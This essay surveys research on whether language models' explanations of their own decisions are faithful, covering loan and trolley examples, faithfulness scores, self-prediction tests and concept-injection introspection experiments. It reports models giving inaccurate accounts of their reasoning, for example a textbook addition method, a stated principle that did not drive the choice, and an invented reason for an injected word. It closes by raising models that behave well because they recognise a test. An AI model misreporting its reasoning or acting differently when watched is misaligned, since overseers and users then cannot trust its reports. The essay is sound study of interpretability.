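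## When a language model explains its own decision

Suppose the bank replaces its table with a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) to decide applications. An employee pastes in Bob's details, gets the answer "refuse", and asks why. The model answers that Bob has no permanent job and is not an EU citizen. A language model can give a convincing reason for a decision whether or not that reason played any part in it, even though the model made the decision itself and so seems better placed than any outside adviser to explain it.

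### What carries over from the bank's table

We can still treat the model as a classifier if only the three features vary in the prompt and we always take the model's most likely answer. It then assigns one decision to each of the eight kinds of applicant, so Bob's refusal has an objective explanation, which the employee could find by running all eight prompts. We take the most likely answer because models usually generate words partly at random, so the same applicant may get different decisions on different runs.

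The reason the model states may be false. For example, it may say it refused an applicant because of their citizenship when it actually refuses everyone without a permanent job, whatever their citizenship. The reason may also be true by luck, or because it is common among lenders, in which case any model trained on enough text about lending could have given it without information about this decision. Or it may be true because whatever caused the decision also shaped the explanation.

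Liu and Lorini's definition of knowledge is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody can identify a set of admissible classifiers in one. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fully determine how it decides, but it may be unable to state the rule, just as people can recognise a face without being able to say how. Its answers about itself may also vary with the wording of the question, and philosophers disagree about whether it knows anything.

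Researchers therefore often ask about privileged access instead. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this idea from the philosophy of mind with hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from what you do and say. A model has privileged access to the causes of its decisions if it can draw on internal information about them that an observer of its behaviour lacks. A model without such access could still explain itself correctly by inferring its rule from a record of its answers, but another model with the same record could do just as well.

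Three tests help to separate the cases:

| Why the model states this reason | Does it predict the model's answers on changed inputs? | Does the model do better than another model with the same record? | Does the report change when the internal cause changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reason is false. | usually not | no | no |
| It is true by luck or general plausibility. | yes | no | no |
| It is true because the model has access to the cause. | yes | yes | yes |

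### A textbook account of addition

A false explanation can sometimes predict every answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

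The school method gives the same sums, so someone who believed this explanation would correctly predict the model's answers. Abductive explanations do not distinguish the two methods either, because both compute the same function. The model's explanation is wrong about the process, and the researchers could discover this only by looking inside the model.

Earlier systems could avoid this problem. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, explained its advice by displaying the rules it had applied. A language model has no such list to display, and its training text contains many descriptions of how people add.

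### Predicting the model's other answers

For a decision about a loan or a patient, we usually care more about which facts mattered than about the internal steps. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether models' explanations reveal those facts. They asked 18 models, including leading ones from late 2025, questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to resign. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Another model then guessed how the tested model would answer a case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it.

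If the predictor's accuracy is a without the explanation and b with it, the explanation's score is

(b − a) / (1 − a)

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves. For example, an increase from 80% to 85% gives a score of 25%.

On 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped when results were averaged over five predictors. The scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decided but left most of the prediction errors uncorrected. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for some of these errors. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor could have scored only 78% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations scored 36%.

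Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it made the car swerve, so the men died both times. Each decision looks reasonable alone, and only comparing them shows that the stated principle did not determine the model's choice.

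Unlike this example, most of the misleading explanations did not look like hidden bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the two people differed in education or occupation. Differences in race, sex or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

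*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a similar comparison with human users as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, which is closer to asking for a contrastive explanation. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues, however, found steady improvement with size in one family of open models but no clear trend among proprietary ones.

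These tests are also much weaker than the definition of an abductive explanation. An abductive explanation must guarantee the decision in every case it fits and have no redundant parts. The tests' scores are averages over a sample of similar cases, and the prediction test does not check for redundant parts.

### Comparing the model with an outsider

A model's explanations can help people predict its decisions even if the model has no access to its reasons. Suppose a model tends both to make decisions and to explain them as a sensible lender would. Its explanations will then help people predict its decisions, although neither influences the other. To find out whether the model has an advantage in explaining its own decisions, we can ask a second model to explain the same decision.

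Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The average score fell in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, but the replacement explanations kept between 88% and 95% of the benefit. The other models also had access to only one answer rather than a record of the tested model's behaviour. Some of the advantage may therefore come from habits that an observer could have learned.

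Felix Binder and colleagues introduced a stricter test in 2024. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the same data to predict the first model's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model's predictions were more accurate.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, applied this test to reasons. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions ending with a line such as "Hint: B", and recorded how its answer changed when they removed the hint. They then trained a copy of Qwen and a copy of a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict these changes. They also trained copies to predict the effects of changes inside Qwen. For instance, they replaced part of Qwen's internal activity on a sentence about Paris with activity from a sentence about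 Rome, and the trained copy had to predict the effect on the next word.

| Explainer | Correct about removing the hint | Correct about changing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The 25-point gap for hints is the strongest evidence from this kind of test that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. The smaller gap for internal changes is harder to interpret because the explainer received the replacement activity as part of its input. That activity was already in Qwen's format, but Llama had to learn to read it. The low scores in the last row show that an ability to explain may appear only after training.

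Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, repeated the comparison with behaviour that arose naturally instead of from planted hints. An automated investigator looked for surprising answers and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It got the function's range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

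Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour, and trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, although Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction in the same pair. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why. Privileged access may be fragile, and Binder's team had also found none when testing a different pair of models with hints. Alternatively, a model may first need to learn its general habits before any private information becomes useful, and this takes more data when the behaviour is more varied.

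Before the training, Qwen3-8B predicted in every case that removing a user's stated opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it predicted this in 82% of the cases where the opinion had affected its answer and 9% of the cases where it had not. Training can therefore make a model's statements about itself much more accurate without giving it any advantage over an outsider.

A model's general knowledge can look like self-knowledge. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their choice of words is. They can sometimes tell from a sentence whether the temperature was high or low. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. They seem to rely on what high-temperature text generally looks like, which any reader could learn.

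### Changing what drives the decision

Another way to test whether an explanation depends on the real cause is to change the cause. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this by training new preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, and gave each one random weights for five attributes. Macbeth might care a great deal about ceiling height and prefer small flats. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

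The researchers used the models' later choices to estimate the weights they were using, then asked the models in separate conversations to report these weights. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the original models, without the new preferences, it was only 0.10 and −0.01. Guessing plausible weights cannot explain this difference, because the weights were random.

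Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters. The correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result they knew of for people, about 0.80. The training also improved reports about preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. They do not claim that the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose small flats may also have trained it to describe itself as preferring them, and it would then not need to use whatever produces its choices to report them correctly.

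Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether a model's explanations follow its current behaviour when that behaviour no longer matches the explanations it was trained on. Training a model to explain itself also changes how it answers, so explanations collected beforehand become partly out of date. They trained Qwen3-8B on these old explanations while penalising it for drifting too far from its original answers. Where the old explanation no longer fitted, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. If it had only memorised its training examples, it would have repeated the old explanations.

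Guo and colleagues also replaced parts of the model's internal activity. When a replacement shifted the model's answer, the explanation shifted in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.53, and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. The explanations followed Qwen's behaviour even when the training examples described Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

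One possible reason is that the model works out its answer again with and without the hint, then reports the difference. Plunkett and colleagues call this self-simulation and consider it only a very limited form of introspection. It is like putting an altered application through the bank's rule, which is a good way to learn about the rule. But anyone who can run the model can make the same comparison more reliably by running it with and without the hint.

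Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested access to internal states more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes. The model must not be able to infer the state from its earlier output, and it must represent the state internally as its own before reporting it. He had only indirect evidence that the models met the last requirement.

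To create a known internal state, Lindsey recorded the model's activity in response to a word, subtracted its average activity for other words, and added the result back while the model was doing something else. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. The injections did not make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain the result.

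In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's earlier reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that reply, the model often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it. The same answer could therefore contain a claim about intention that depended on the model's internal state and an invented reason.

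Later studies disagree about how much such reports reveal. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reproduced the detection of injected concepts in large open models. The models could detect an injection without reliably identifying the concept, and often guessed common ones such as "apple". By contrast, *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that models' responses carried information about which concept was injected, which noise or a bias towards "yes" could not produce. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) located internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where in the text it says the injection occurred.

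Even a report that depends on an internal state may be a poor measure of it. *Don't Ask* (2026) changed models' internal representations of emotions and asked the models to rate their states numerically. The ratings moved as expected but were not specific to the state in question, and larger models did no better.

The clearest negative result is in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), which altered the internal activity of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet a simple statistical test of the same activity distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. A model trained specifically to report such changes classified all 200 of its test runs correctly.

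The models therefore contained the information but did not express it in their answers. This is the closest parallel to the gap between objective and subjective explanation, since a system can contain the facts that determine its decision and still be unable to report them. Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion weights, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

### Self-knowledge or plausible talk

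This evidence may mean that models have learned to talk plausibly about themselves. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates an explanation by the same process as any other text, without separate information about how it reached its decision. This accounts well for the school-book addition, the invented reason for "bread", and the fact that an outsider's explanation is usually almost as useful as the model's own.

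This account has much more trouble with the injected concepts, because nothing in the visible text told the model that anything had happened or which concept to name. It also doesn't explain why Qwen did so much better than Llama after Li and colleagues trained both on the same examples, or why Guo and colleagues' model departed from its training examples to match its own behaviour. A shared process doesn't rule out access either, since the explanations in Guo and colleagues' experiment were accurate exactly when they drew on the same internal activity as the answers.

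The other reading is that models have some self-knowledge, but only of a few things and often only after training. This fits the successes but not the failures. If Qwen can tell when a hint influenced it, it is unclear why it has no advantage over Llama in predicting the effects of other changes to a prompt, or why the models in Ferrara's study could not report changes that a simple test could find. Saying that the ability is narrow explains little unless defenders of this reading can predict where it will appear.

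The evidence favours a limited version of the second reading. Some reports depend on internal causes, but readers can't tell which ones from the model's fluency. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise treats privileged access as possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not as universal or reliable.

The bank's employee should therefore treat the model's reason for refusing Bob as a hypothesis. Three more prompts could confirm it, whatever led the model to state it. Two would check that either a permanent job or EU citizenship alone would have got Bob the loan. The third would check that the model also refuses an applicant with none of the three features, since the model may not be monotone.

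If Bob had sent a long letter instead of three facts, the employee could not try every variation, but the model's explanation could suggest which parts to change first. Karvonen and colleagues point out that researchers may also want to know whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognised a test. No simple edit to the prompt would settle this, so a reliable self-report would be especially valuable, but researchers could not easily tell whether the report was true.
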